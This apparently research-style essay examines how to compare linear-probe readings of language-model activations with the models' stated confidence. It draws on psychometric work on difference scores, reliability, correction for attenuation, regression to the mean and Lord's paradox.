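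The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so anything that predicts one model's success also mostly predicts the others'. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was masking an advantage for each model's own activations, so they tested the same probes on only the questions where two models disagreed. When they repeated the analysis with the larger Qwen-3-32B included, each model's own activations had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, on two sets of factual questions, but no advantage on a large set of mathematics problems.

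This is the best evidence here that a probe reads something specific to the model, at least for facts, where each model has memorised different things. But it probably overstates how much. On these questions, whenever one model is right the other is wrong, so any signal that the other model will succeed is misleading about the first model and makes the other model's probe perform worse. That could happen only if activations hold something model-specific, so the finding stands, but a small advantage may be even smaller than it appears.

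*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with whole models. Llama3-70B, trained to predict whether it would answer exam-style questions correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama3-70B, was right 78.2% of the time. These accuracies are weak evidence by themselves. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well.

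Their later experiments are more telling. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers of eight models, and it then judged Llama3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890. A version trained only on Llama3.1-8B's answers reached 0.857, and Llama3.1-8B's own verbal confidence reached 0.805. The judge had the text of the answers and a long record of which ones were right, but no access to Llama's activations. This supports the suspicion that a probe owes part of its lead to its marked training examples.

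The answer text can be enough to predict correctness even without a trained judge. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of checking them, ten visible features of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models tended to fail by writing fragments, which any reader could see.

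### A probe can be accurate about something else

Difficulty predicts whether an answer is right, but a probe can also detect almost perfectly a property that barely matters for the answer, as with the injected errors in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk built 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and 1,400 versions of them, most with the result of an earlier step replaced by a wrong one. Some wrong results were off by one, some were ten times too large, and others came from using the wrong operator, unit or percentage. The model then had to continue from the corrupted step. Each corrupted version had an uncorrupted counterpart, so the probe could not succeed by detecting how hard the problem was.

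The near-perfect detection held for all five model variants, including one with extended reasoning. The probes also detected a kind of error left out of their training, with an AUROC above 0.91. The models' wording gave almost no sign of the corruption. The four variants without extended reasoning never hedged, and when asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, with similar error rates for both.

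Even so, the probes did no better than chance at predicting failures, meaning cases where an injected error turns a right answer into a wrong one. This is partly because, in the variants without extended reasoning, corruption lowered accuracy by at most about 8 points, from a starting level of 23–31%. If accuracy falls from 30% to 22%, even a perfect detector of corruption predicts right answers with an AUROC of only 0.55. A model's report would therefore lose little information about correctness by leaving out what this probe detects.

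The experiment is limited evidence against probes in general. Goel and colleagues trained these probes to detect corruption, then scored them on failure. A probe trained on failure might have found a signal in the same activations. Failures were also rare, because the models solved so few of the clean problems and a problem they got wrong in both versions didn't count as a failure. But the result does show that a probe with a high AUROC on one property may be a poor standard for judging reports about another.

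### What a report gains by moving towards the probe

If a report copies a probe exactly, the gap is zero, but the report is only as good as the probe. A report that copied the arithmetic probes would give confidence scores that perform at roughly chance. On the naming task, a model that stated its probe's score would improve from 0.50–0.59 to 0.58–0.72, but one that stated P(True) would reach 0.72–0.84. On Sarfati and colleagues' main forecasting test, where report and probe were level in AUROC, copying the probe would improve only the calibration.

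Part of the way there, the gain depends on what the report already contains. Let r be the report, p the probe's score and y the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Expanding the squares gives:

Brier(report) = average of (r − p)² + Brier(probe) + 2 × average of (r − p)(p − y)

If the probe is calibrated and the report adds no information to it, the last term is zero. A narrowing gap is then progress, because every reduction in the squared gap improves the report's Brier score by the same amount, until the report's score equals the probe's.

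If the report contains information the probe lacks, the last term is negative and moving the report towards the probe can make it worse. Suppose 6 of 10 answers are right and the probe gives 0.6 to all of them, while the report gives 0.9 to the right answers and 0.3 to the wrong ones. The report's Brier score is 0.042. Changing every report to 0.6 closes the gap, but it raises the Brier score to 0.24 and removes the distinction between right and wrong answers. Checking for this requires knowing which answers are right, so the comparison is much harder for reported states that have no answer key.

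A probe that reads difficulty can still be useful. Xia and colleagues defend theirs as a signal for deployment but deny that it is evidence of self-knowledge. It takes a single pass and is available before the model starts writing. The baseline that beat it needs five other models and the right answer, so researchers can use it to test what a probe is reading but not to flag new questions. Someone deciding which answers to double-check can use the probe's warning whether it comes from introspection or from the question's difficulty.

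A probe that predicts the outcome better than the model's report is enough to support a claim about usefulness. To support the claim that the model is failing to report its own state, the probe must also outperform predictions based on the question's difficulty, the answer's text and other models' records. So far, the model-specific part that remains after such comparisons is small. If a report becomes nearly as accurate as a probe that mostly detects difficulty, users get better warnings about hard questions, but this doesn't show that the model has become better at reporting on itself.

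## What is wrong with difference scores, and when are they sound?

A difference score is one score subtracted from another, so the gap between a probe and a report is a difference score. Psychologists used such scores long before probes existed. They subtracted a pupil's score before a course from the score after it, or a person's rating of themselves from their rating of who they would like to be. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, concluded that gain scores are "rarely useful", even after statistical adjustment. They extended the argument to any two measures on the same numerical scale, which covers a probe score and a stated confidence.

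The dispute that followed lasted decades. Defenders of difference scores corrected much of what the critics had said about reliability, but did less to answer the complaint that a difference score doesn't show how each component contributes to it.

### The reliability of a difference

Take one question and write the probe's score as P = p + e and the report's as R = r + f, where p and r are true scores and e and f are random errors. Suppose that P and R have the same variance V across questions, and that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. Call the correlation between P and R c. Then:

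total variance of P − R = V + V − 2cV = 2V(1 − c)

true variance of P − R = rel(P)·V + rel(R)·V − 2cV = 2V(mean reliability − c)

The term 2cV is the same in both lines because unrelated errors add nothing to the covariance. Dividing the second line by the first gives the reliability of the gap:

reliability of the gap = (mean reliability of the parts − c) / (1 − c)

Here is the result when both parts have a reliability of 0.8 and V is 1:

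| Correlation between report and probe | Total variance of the gap | Part due to noise | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The noise is the same in every row, but the true disagreement falls because subtraction removes whatever the two signals share. So if training brings a model's reports into line with the probe, the gap on individual questions becomes a less reliable measure, even though neither signal has become noisier. At a correlation of 0.75, four fifths of the variation in the gap from question to question is noise. The questions with the largest remaining gaps will then mostly be ones with large measurement errors, and their gaps will tend to shrink on a second measurement (regression to the mean).

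Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, credits Johns (1981) with the point that the conditions for an unreliable difference, including a high correlation between its two parts, are common. Researchers usually measure both parts with similar instruments and often have reasons to expect them to be correlated. Many researchers accept a difference score if its reliability reaches 0.70, but Johns thought they should compare it with the reliability of the two parts analysed together, which is usually higher.

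### What the defenders corrected

The formula above assumes equal variances, and that turns out to be the assumption least favourable to difference scores. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, use a general version. With standard deviations s(P) and s(R), it is:

reliability = [rel(P)·s(P)² + rel(R)·s(R)² − 2c·s(P)·s(R)] / [s(P)² + s(R)² − 2c·s(P)·s(R)]

When two scores are equally reliable, the difference between them is least reliable if their standard deviations are equal. Textbook tables mostly showed that case, though in practice teaching or treatment often changes how widely people's scores spread.

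Unequal spread is normal for stated confidence, since many models give nearly every answer 90% or more. Suppose the probe's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the reports' only 0.05, with both reliabilities at 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6. The gap's reliability is then 0.72, compared with 0.50 if the spreads were equal, but the gap correlates at 0.97 with the probe's score alone. If a model always states 90%, the gap is the probe's score minus 0.9, so it is exactly as reliable as the probe and none of its variation comes from the report.

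Williams and Zimmerman's other main correction is for shared errors. If something random pushes both scores the same way, subtraction removes it, and the difference is more reliable than the simple formula implies. Cronbach and Furby had already distinguished "linked" observations, such as two scores from one sitting, from independent ones. A stated confidence and a probe score from the same trace are linked, because a persuasive line of reasoning that happens to appear in one run may raise both.

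For linked scores, the correlation in the numerator has to come from separate runs, and the one in the denominator from the same run. Suppose both reliabilities are 0.8, and the correlation between report and probe score is 0.6 across runs and 0.7 within a run. The gap's reliability is then (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.7), or 0.67. Using 0.7 in both places would wrongly give 0.33. With language models, two runs on the same question can also end in different answers, such as York and Glasgow. The confidence should then differ, and that difference shouldn't count as error. Comparing only runs with the same answer avoids this problem.

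Averaging K runs of the model also helps, because it divides the random error variance by K and so raises reliability from ρ to Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). A gap with a reliability of 0.20 reaches 0.50 with four runs per question and 0.80 with sixteen. More runs can therefore largely fix an unreliable gap, but they don't average out errors in the probe's weights. Averaging those out requires refitting the probe on other training examples.

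Others have also defended the difference score. Williams and Zimmerman cite favourable results from Rogosa and Willett (1983), and quote a later paper in which Willett calls it an unbiased measure of individual growth. Zumbo (1999), in *The simple difference score as an inherently poor measure of change*, judged the old criticism to be partly true but mostly myth.

### Average gaps and individual gaps

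Low reliability matters for some claims and hardly at all for others. If the true gap is the same for every item, its reliability is zero, however precisely it is measured. For example, if a model's stated confidence were 20 points above the probe on every question, give or take a tiny error, we would know the gap almost perfectly, but its reliability would be zero. Williams and Zimmerman discuss Collins's version of this case in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys* and conclude that classical reliability does not capture what people mean by precision.

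Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, went further. They argued that, when researchers compare groups, a statistical test on difference scores is most powerful when the reliability of those scores is zero. This is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the average gap is 0.05 and a researcher measures it on 100 questions:

| True spread of the gap (SD) | Noise (SD) | Reliability | Standard error of the mean | Mean divided by its standard error |
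|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 | 5.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.022 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 2.5 |

The test is strongest in the top row, where reliability is zero, because every question has the same true gap and only noise makes the estimated mean uncertain. Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, added that zero is the extreme case of a continuous relation in which power falls as reliability rises.

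Noise still reduces power. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989) argued in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions* that a powerful test on a difference requires reliable measurement of the outcome. The bottom two rows show how this claim and the earlier one can both hold. With the true spread fixed, removing the noise raises both reliability and power. Power rises as reliability falls only when reliability falls because the items have become more alike.

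There was never much disagreement about using difference scores to estimate average change. Even Cronbach and Furby, who were hostile to gain scores, wrote that the difference between two sample means is the best available estimate of the mean difference. *Review of issues about classical change scores*, a 2018 paper in *Psychometrika*, attributes the persistent bad reputation of change scores to a confusion between how much each person changes and how much people differ in their change. It recommends judging reliability and precision separately at each level.

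For language models, the levels are something like this:

| Claim | What has to be precise | Does a low item-level reliability undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| The average gap fell from 0.12 to 0.05 | Both averages | No, if there are enough questions |
| This question has a larger gap than that one | The gap on each question | Yes |
| Questions with large gaps share some feature | The ordering of gaps across questions | It weakens the observed relation, and more questions make up for only part of the loss |
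| Model A has a larger average gap than model B | Each model's average | No, but prompts and probes can still bias the comparison |

However precise it is, an average gap still does not show which of the two scores has moved.

### A difference hides its parts

Edwards, who studied how well people fit their jobs, regards this objection as decisive. In *Ten Difference Score Myths* (2001), he calls it a myth that low reliability is the only serious problem with difference scores, and argues that the other problems would rule them out even if the scores were perfectly reliable.

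Consider how the gap depends on some feature x of a question, such as how obscure its subject is. If each signal changes in a straight line with x, then:

P = a₀ + a₁x + e

R = b₀ + b₁x + f

P − R = (a₀ − b₀) + (a₁ − b₁)x + (e − f)

The coefficient for the gap is the probe's coefficient minus the report's. Suppose it is −0.10, so the gap falls by 0.10 with each step in obscurity. The probe's score may have fallen by 0.15 and the report's by 0.05, in which case the model lowers its stated confidence on obscure subjects, but not enough. Or the probe's score may not have changed while the report's rose by 0.10, in which case the model states more confidence the less familiar the subject is. The gap's coefficient is the same for these two very different faults. A coefficient of zero is also ambiguous, because obscurity may affect neither signal or lower both by the same amount.

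In a 1995 article, Edwards recommended that when a difference is the outcome, researchers keep its two parts as separate outcomes and estimate both equations together. This loses nothing, because subtracting the coefficients gives the coefficient for the gap, and joint estimation gives its standard error. Bednall and Zhang (2020), in *Modeling (in)congruence between dependent variables*, split disagreement into a directional part, in which one measure tends to be higher than the other, and a nondirectional part, in which the two differ without a consistent direction. They also proposed an extension for cases where the true value is known, as it is when an answer key exists.

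Cronbach and Furby raised the related point that subtracting R from P gives both a weight of one, and there is seldom a reason to think that weight is right. If a model's reports use only a tenth of the scale, P minus some multiple of R might track what we care about better than P − R does. Cronbach and Furby thought it was usually better to use the two variables separately and find out how much weight each should get.

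### When the gap is used to predict something

Researchers may also want to use the gap as a predictor, for example to test whether a large difference between report and probe on a question is a sign that the answer is wrong. But the gap can predict well even if only one of its parts matters. Edwards describes researchers who subtracted people's expectations of a job from their experience of it, found that the difference predicted satisfaction, and concluded that meeting expectations matters. When other researchers entered the two parts separately, satisfaction depended on the experience, whatever people had expected. Similarly, if a model always states 90%, the gap predicts wrong answers exactly as well as the probe does. A paper could then correctly report that "the gap predicts errors" even though the model's report added nothing to the prediction.

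Using the size of the gap, without its sign, builds in more assumptions. Let Z be the share of repeated runs in which the model gets a question wrong, and suppose a researcher predicts it from the squared gap:

Z = b₀ + k(P − R)² = b₀ + kP² − 2kPR + kR²

This is a special case of a general quadratic equation:

Z = b₀ + b₁P + b₂R + b₃P² + b₄PR + b₅R²

Edwards (2007) explains in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology* that using the squared difference imposes four constraints on the quadratic regression equation: b₁ = 0, b₂ = 0, b₃ = b₅ and b₄ = −2b₃. Using the absolute difference imposes similar constraints on an equation with separate slopes for P > R and P < R.

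For confidence, these constraints are hard to believe. They force the predicted error rate to be the same wherever report and probe agree. For example, the gap is zero whether both give 0.95 or both give 0.05, so the equation has to predict the same error rate in either case. The constraints also make an overstatement of 0.3 equivalent to an understatement of 0.3.

Polynomial regression means fitting the general equation and testing the constraints instead of assuming them. Edwards treats the fitted equation as a surface over the plane of P and R, and examines its shape along two lines. Along the line P = R, the surface's slope where P and R are zero is b₁ + b₂ and its curvature is b₃ + b₄ + b₅. Both should be zero if only disagreement matters. Along the line P = −R, with both scores centred on the middle of their scales, the slope at the same point is b₁ − b₂ and the curvature is b₃ − b₄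 + b₅. These measure the effect of disagreement.

In his worked example, 358 job seekers rated how much variety a job offered, how much variety they wanted, and how satisfied they were with the job. They were more satisfied when both variety ratings were high than when both were low, and satisfaction peaked where the job offered somewhat more variety than they wanted. A squared difference would have hidden both findings, because using one assumes that satisfaction peaks where the two ratings are equal and is the same whether both are high or both low.

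In his 1994 article, Edwards reports that relaxing the constraints difference scores impose nearly tripled, on average, the variance explained in job satisfaction in earlier data on job attributes. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because adding terms to an equation can never lower the variance it explains in the same data. Tisak and Smith, whom he was answering, called such comparisons "inherently unfair" for a similar reason. Edwards answers with a standard F-test, which accounts for the extra terms. If the equation with relaxed constraints does not fit significantly better, the difference score's assumptions may be acceptable.

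Polynomial regression also has limits. It uses measured scores, which contain random error, and the squares and products of those scores are even noisier. It also needs questions on which report and probe clearly disagree. Edwards points out that when the two scores being compared are highly correlated, nearly all cases lie close to the line of agreement, so the effects of disagreement are hard to detect by any method. Data from a model whose reports have moved close to the probe would have this problem.

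Some researchers try to avoid these problems by sorting cases into groups, such as "overestimates", "underestimates" and "accurate". Edwards calls these groups difference scores in disguise, because forming them requires subtraction, and they also discard information. Cutting a normally distributed difference into three equal groups loses about 26% of the variance it could explain, which reduces statistical power as much as dropping about 28% of the sample.

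Johns suggested that researchers could instead ask people for the difference directly. For a language model, this would mean asking how far its stated confidence is from its real confidence. Edwards objects that this only leaves the subtraction to the respondent, and there is evidence that respondents do not subtract. In data on 13 features of jobs, people rated what they had, what they wanted and the discrepancy. If they had subtracted, the first two ratings would have predicted the third almost perfectly, but the median share of variance explained was 28%.

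### Noise makes an absolute gap too large

Averaging absolute differences stops random errors from cancelling, as well as real gaps, so noise pushes the average up.

Suppose report and probe agree perfectly in their true scores on every question. The measured gap is then pure noise. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, its average absolute size is:

average |noise| = s·√(2/π) ≈ 0.8·s

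If the report's noise has a standard deviation of 0.06, the probe's noise has one of 0.08, and the two are independent, the gap's noise has a standard deviation of √(0.06² + 0.08²), or 0.10. A researcher will then find an average absolute gap of 0.08 even when the underlying signals agree perfectly. Averaging four runs per question before taking the difference halves the noise and reduces this spurious gap to 0.04, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.02.

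The inflation depends on how large the true gap is:

| True gap on every question | Measured with 1 run | With 4 runs | With 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Noise hardly matters when the true gap is 0.20, because it almost never changes the sign of the difference. But when the true gap is small, the measured gap may be mostly noise. With one run per question, a model with perfect agreement looks only slightly better than one with a true gap of 0.05.

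An absolute gap can narrow even if the model's average report stays the same. A team that takes one sample per question in its first paper and ten in its second will find a smaller gap in the second, other things being equal. Lowering the sampling randomness would also narrow the gap, as would training that makes the model's replies more repetitive. Random errors cancel in the average signed gap, so it doesn't have this bias, but real disagreements in opposite directions cancel too.

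Squared gaps are easier to correct for noise than absolute gaps. Noise adds exactly s² to the average squared gap, so one can subtract it if repeated runs give an estimate of s. Equivalently, one can measure the gap on each question in two separate runs and multiply the two results. If the errors are independent, they average out, and the mean product estimates the average squared true gap without inflation. An error in the probe's weights would remain, because it is the same in both runs.

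### When is it safe to correct for error?

Random error also pulls the correlation between report and probe towards zero, so researchers may want to estimate what the correlation would be without it. The textbook correction goes back to Spearman in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(rel(P)·rel(R))

With both reliabilities at 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.75 becomes 0.94 after correction for measurement error. True scores that correlate at 0.94 leave little real disagreement for the gap to measure, which is the same problem shown in the table on reliability.

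Problems arise when the reliabilities are low and must be estimated. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, studied this for numbers computed from trained models, which change with the training seed or the wording of the prompt. They took two scores for how hard a training image is for an image classifier: the size of the classifier's error early in training, and how much its probability for the right class fluctuates during training. Within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image set, they correlated the two scores over about 500 images, using two training seeds. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or even negative. Dividing by them gave impossible correlations, larger than one, in 70 of the 100 classes, with the largest at about 24,000.

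Using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities does not solve this. Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the correction is still infinite in any finite sample that meets some fairly mild conditions, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, the danger fades quickly as the number of items or the true reliability grows.

Li and Ni instead propose correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities pass a significance test. The correction then divides by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities rather than the estimates, which makes it smaller. If either reliability fails the test, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and says so. In simulations with 50 items, three repeats and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time and did no better than never correcting it. With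 500 items, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Li and Ni do not claim it is the best possible rule, and another method did better when the true correlation was high.

The correction also requires the errors in the two measures to be independent. Errors in scores from the same training run correlated at 0.28, and in a simulation an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. Li and Ni therefore took each score from a different seed. Across all 50,000 training images, the correction then raised a correlation of 0.64 to 0.88, and a different method gave 0.93. The analogous step here would be to correlate stated confidence from one run with the probe's score from another. Studies of confidence often have thousands of questions, so they should be able to meet the other requirements. However, Li and Ni tested the correction on image classifiers and simulated data, not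 on reports and probes.

Averaging over more repeats can't fix every problem. Li and Ni distinguish replicates, which can be averaged, from protocols, which change what is being measured and need separate results. The wording of an instruction is a replicate. The number of solved examples in the prompt is a protocol, because researchers state it when they report a score. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which describes neither setting. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons of models on four question sets, and averaging still produced a single winner in 15 of them. Most of the reversals involved that Llama model, and its drop on ARC-Easy disappeared when the examples were given as earlier turns of a chat.

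One model's lead over another and a change in the gap after training are both difference scores. Under Li and Ni's rule, the format in which a model states its confidence should count as a protocol. Ghosh and colleagues found near-zero correlations between three formats, which suggests that averaging over formats would be a poor idea. Li and Ni also found that a single prompt was a weak measure of how hard each question was for a model. Its reliability, calculated with the two settings pooled, was at most 0.65 for each of the 15 models they tested. Averaging 16 prompts would raise a reliability of 0.65 to about 0.97.

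A corrected correlation can show that report and probe would agree closely across the whole set of questions if we could measure them without error, but it does not show the true gap on any one question.

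## Can the gap shrink through regression to the mean?

A team that wants to improve a model's reports will often start with the questions where report and probe are furthest apart. Those gaps will probably be smaller at the next measurement, even if the team hasn't changed the model. Some were large because the report really is far from the probe's score, but others were large because random error pushed the two apart on that run, and picking the largest gaps picks out a disproportionate number of these. On the next run the errors are new and average out to zero. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in an 1886 paper on human height.

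The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the gap:

expected second gap = mean + reliability × (first gap − mean)

Suppose a model's stated confidence is on average 0.20 above the probe's score. (The report is the higher of the two in all the examples below, so they give the size of the gap and leave out its minus sign.) With a reliability of 0.5, half of the variance between questions is noise, and any group of questions picked for its measured gaps moves halfway back to the mean:

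| First gap | Expected second gap |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.10 |

The formula assumes that the errors on the two occasions are independent, that the model and the amount of noise have not changed, and that the gaps are roughly normally distributed.

Small gaps grow while large ones shrink, so the average over all questions stays at 0.20. Regression to the mean can therefore explain a fall among the worst questions, but not a fall in the average over a full, unselected set. Averaging several runs reduces the effect. With four runs per question, the reliability rises to 0.80, and questions selected for a gap of 0.40 average 0.36 when measured again.

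Xia and colleagues measured regression to the mean in their naming experiment. They picked words that a model had never managed to name, which set the starting success rate at zero. But a word that a model produces on 10% of tries has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 samples. In a plain retry of 20 samples, 11.2% of the English words and 4.5% of the Chinese words came back. Xia and colleagues call this the regression-to-the-mean term and use it, instead of zero, as the baseline for measuring the benefit of a first-letter hint.

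Such a baseline has to repeat the original procedure exactly. In an earlier version of the comparison, the models reasoned step by step on the retry and recovered 34.8% of the English words with five samples. A plain retry with five samples recovers 3.8%, so nearly all of the 34.8% came from the reasoning.

### Choosing questions, models and layers

Regression to the mean is easiest to see when a team trains on the questions with the largest measured gaps. If measured gaps have a mean of 0.20, a standard deviation of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.5, the tenth of questions with the largest gaps average 0.46 on the first measurement and 0.33 on the second. A team that trained on these questions between the two measurements could report closing 28% of the gap, even if the training did nothing.

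One remedy is to select the questions using one run and measure the starting gap on another, which has new random errors. In medicine this often falls short, because two blood pressure readings from the same visit share whatever was unusual about that day. Runs of an unchanged model don't have that problem, but they do share any errors in the probe's weights. If such an error makes a question's gap large, the gap will stay large until someone refits the probe, and will then tend to shrink.

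The same thing happens when a lab retests the model with the largest measured gap. Suppose ten models all have a true average gap of 0.20, and the lab measures each with a standard error of 0.03. The largest of the ten measured gaps will be about 0.25 on average. If the lab works on that model and then tests it on fresh questions, it should expect a gap of 0.20 even if the work had no effect. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, warn against treating the change in a group picked for extreme values as an estimate of the change in the whole population.

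Training a probe on every layer and reporting the best one can inflate the probe's score, because the best score partly reflects luck on the test questions. If no layer carries any signal, and a researcher tries ten independent layers with a standard error of 0.05 each, the best AUROC will be about 0.58. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so 80 layers amount to far fewer than 80 independent tries, but some of the bias remains.

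Xia and colleagues found this in their own probes, which were meant to separate the unnamed words a model could recognise from those it could not. When they chose the layer using the same data they scored the probes on, the AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. They then used nested cross-validation, choosing the layer on four fifths of the words, scoring the probe on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. The range fell to 0.49–0.62, and only one of the eight confidence intervals excluded 0.5.

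The models' stated ratings were near chance on the same distinction, so most of the apparent gap between probe and report disappeared without any change to a model. By contrast, scores barely changed for the probes that predicted whether a model would fail to name a word at all, going from 0.60–0.72 to 0.58–0.72. Those probes had a stronger signal and many more training cases.

A team would also see the gap narrow if it picked the layer where the probe scored highest in its first study, partly by luck, and kept that layer for its second. Xi and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer using validation questions.

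### Why the largest gaps seem to improve most

Researchers can run into the same effect without selecting anything, by comparing each question's change with its starting gap. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the correlation between the two:

correlation of change with start = (r·s₁ − s₀) / √(s₀² + s₁² − 2r·s₀·s₁)

Here r is the correlation between the first and second measurements, and s₀ and s₁ are their standard deviations. If the two standard deviations are equal, this reduces to −√((1 − r)/2):

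| Correlation between first and second gap | Correlation of change with starting gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 |

The correlation is negative because the change is the later gap minus the starting gap. With a reliability of 0.5 and no change to the model, r is 0.5 and the correlation is −0.50. A paper could then report that training helped most where the gap was largest, with a very small p-value, because the usual test compares −0.50 with zero. Chiolero and colleagues describe this mistake in trials of blood pressure drugs. Pressure fell most in the patients who started highest, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent for them. The relation disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

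Oldham suggested in 1962 correlating the change with the average of the two measurements instead. The covariance between Y₁ − Y₀ and Y₁ + Y₀ is s₁² − s₀², so this correlation is zero whenever the spread is the same on both occasions, whatever r is. Oldham expected the spread to stay the same "unless some agent has caused a change of standard deviation". If training really shrinks large gaps more than small ones, the gaps should end up less spread out.

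Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to stroke in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. The rule holds that most patients regain about 70% of the movement they could regain. Critics objected that the arithmetic alone could produce a strong correlation between initial impairment and recovery. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that patients' scores are typically much less spread out at follow-up, which the arithmetic doesn't explain. They accept that a ceiling on the scale could also reduce the spread, so Oldham's method can rule out one artefact but doesn't establish the cause.

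Oldham's method has other limits. Taking one sample per question before training and ten afterwards would also reduce the spread, because averaging removes noise from the second measurement only. Chiolero and colleagues add that the method relates change to the midpoint, not to the start, and that it can mislead when cases truly change by different amounts. In their simulations of children's body mass index, a correction by Blomqvist gave the right answer on average, as long as the researcher had an accurate figure for the measurement error:

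corrected slope = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k)

The slope comes from regressing change on starting value, and k is the share of the variance that is error, or 1 minus the reliability. In the example above, the observed slope is −0.5 and k is 0.5, so the corrected slope is zero. Asking a model the same question again takes little effort, so k should be easier to estimate for language models than for patients.

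### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Psychologists have long argued over a similar comparison in people. In 1999 Kruger and Dunning tested people on skills such as logic and grammar and asked them how well they had done. The lowest scorers greatly overestimated themselves, while high scorers, if anything, underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice this.

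*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* recounts Krueger and Mueller's 2002 objection that regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone guesses that they did better than 60% of people, whatever their skill. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, overestimates by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average is 87.5, underestimates by 27.5. The overestimates are real, but they aren't evidence that low skill damages self-knowledge, because nobody in this example has more insight than anybody else. Similarly, a model whose stated confidence is always 90% is most overconfident on the hardest questions, but its reports are no less informative there than on easy ones.

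Critics also object to "double-dipping", or using the same test score both to sort people into groups and to judge their estimates. Someone who has bad luck on the test lands in the low group and also appears to have overestimated. *Skill and self-knowledge* avoids this by measuring skill on a separate block of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated more. The correlation between skill and error was −0.42 when people estimated their own score and −0.53 when they compared themselves with others. But an analysis attributed these correlations overwhelmingly to performance, and little or nothing to differences in self-insight. Even this design leaves some regression to the mean from noise in the self-estimates.

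The Dunning-Kruger pattern is well established, but researchers still dispute its cause. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) found that people misjudged their own intelligence by similar amounts at every level of ability, and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes that result to the way they recoded people's self-ratings. A reply in The Psychologist defends the effect by listing groups that show it, including medical residents, gun owners and tournament chess players. This is weak evidence against the critics, because an artefact would also appear in those groups. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* makes a better case, citing two of the original experiments and later research that regression does not seem to explain.

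A researcher who sorts questions by the probe's scores and then compares the reports with those scores in each group is also double-dipping. Questions that the probe happens to score too low end up in the low group, where their reports look overconfident. Comparing the reports with actual outcomes instead avoids this.

Xi and colleagues sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions by the model's stated confidence. In the lowest tenth, the model stated 0.675 on average, the probe gave 0.191, and 14.1% of the answers were right. Sorting would tend to put reports that were too low by chance in this group, so it can't explain why the reports here were far too high. The share of right answers, which played no part in the sorting, was much closer to the probe's score than to the stated confidence.

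### Lord's paradox

Comparing two models that start with different gaps raises another problem. *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons* (Lord, 1967) describes a hypothetical university that weighs its students in September and June to see whether its dining hall food affects men and women differently. Individual students gain or lose weight, but within each sex the distribution of weights is the same in June as in September. One statistician compares the average changes, which are both zero, and sees no difference. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men weigh more on average in June.

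Both calculations are correct. If a man and a woman each weigh 65 kg, he may be light for a man and she may be heavy for a woman. On average, his weight will move up towards the men's mean and hers down towards the women's.

The two methods can even favour different models. Suppose that within each model, a question that starts 0.10 above the average gap ends 0.05 above it:

| | Model A | Model B |
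|---|---|---|
| Average gap before training | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average gap after training | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Change in the average | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Expected final gap on a question that started at 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Change on such a question | −0.01 | −0.07 |

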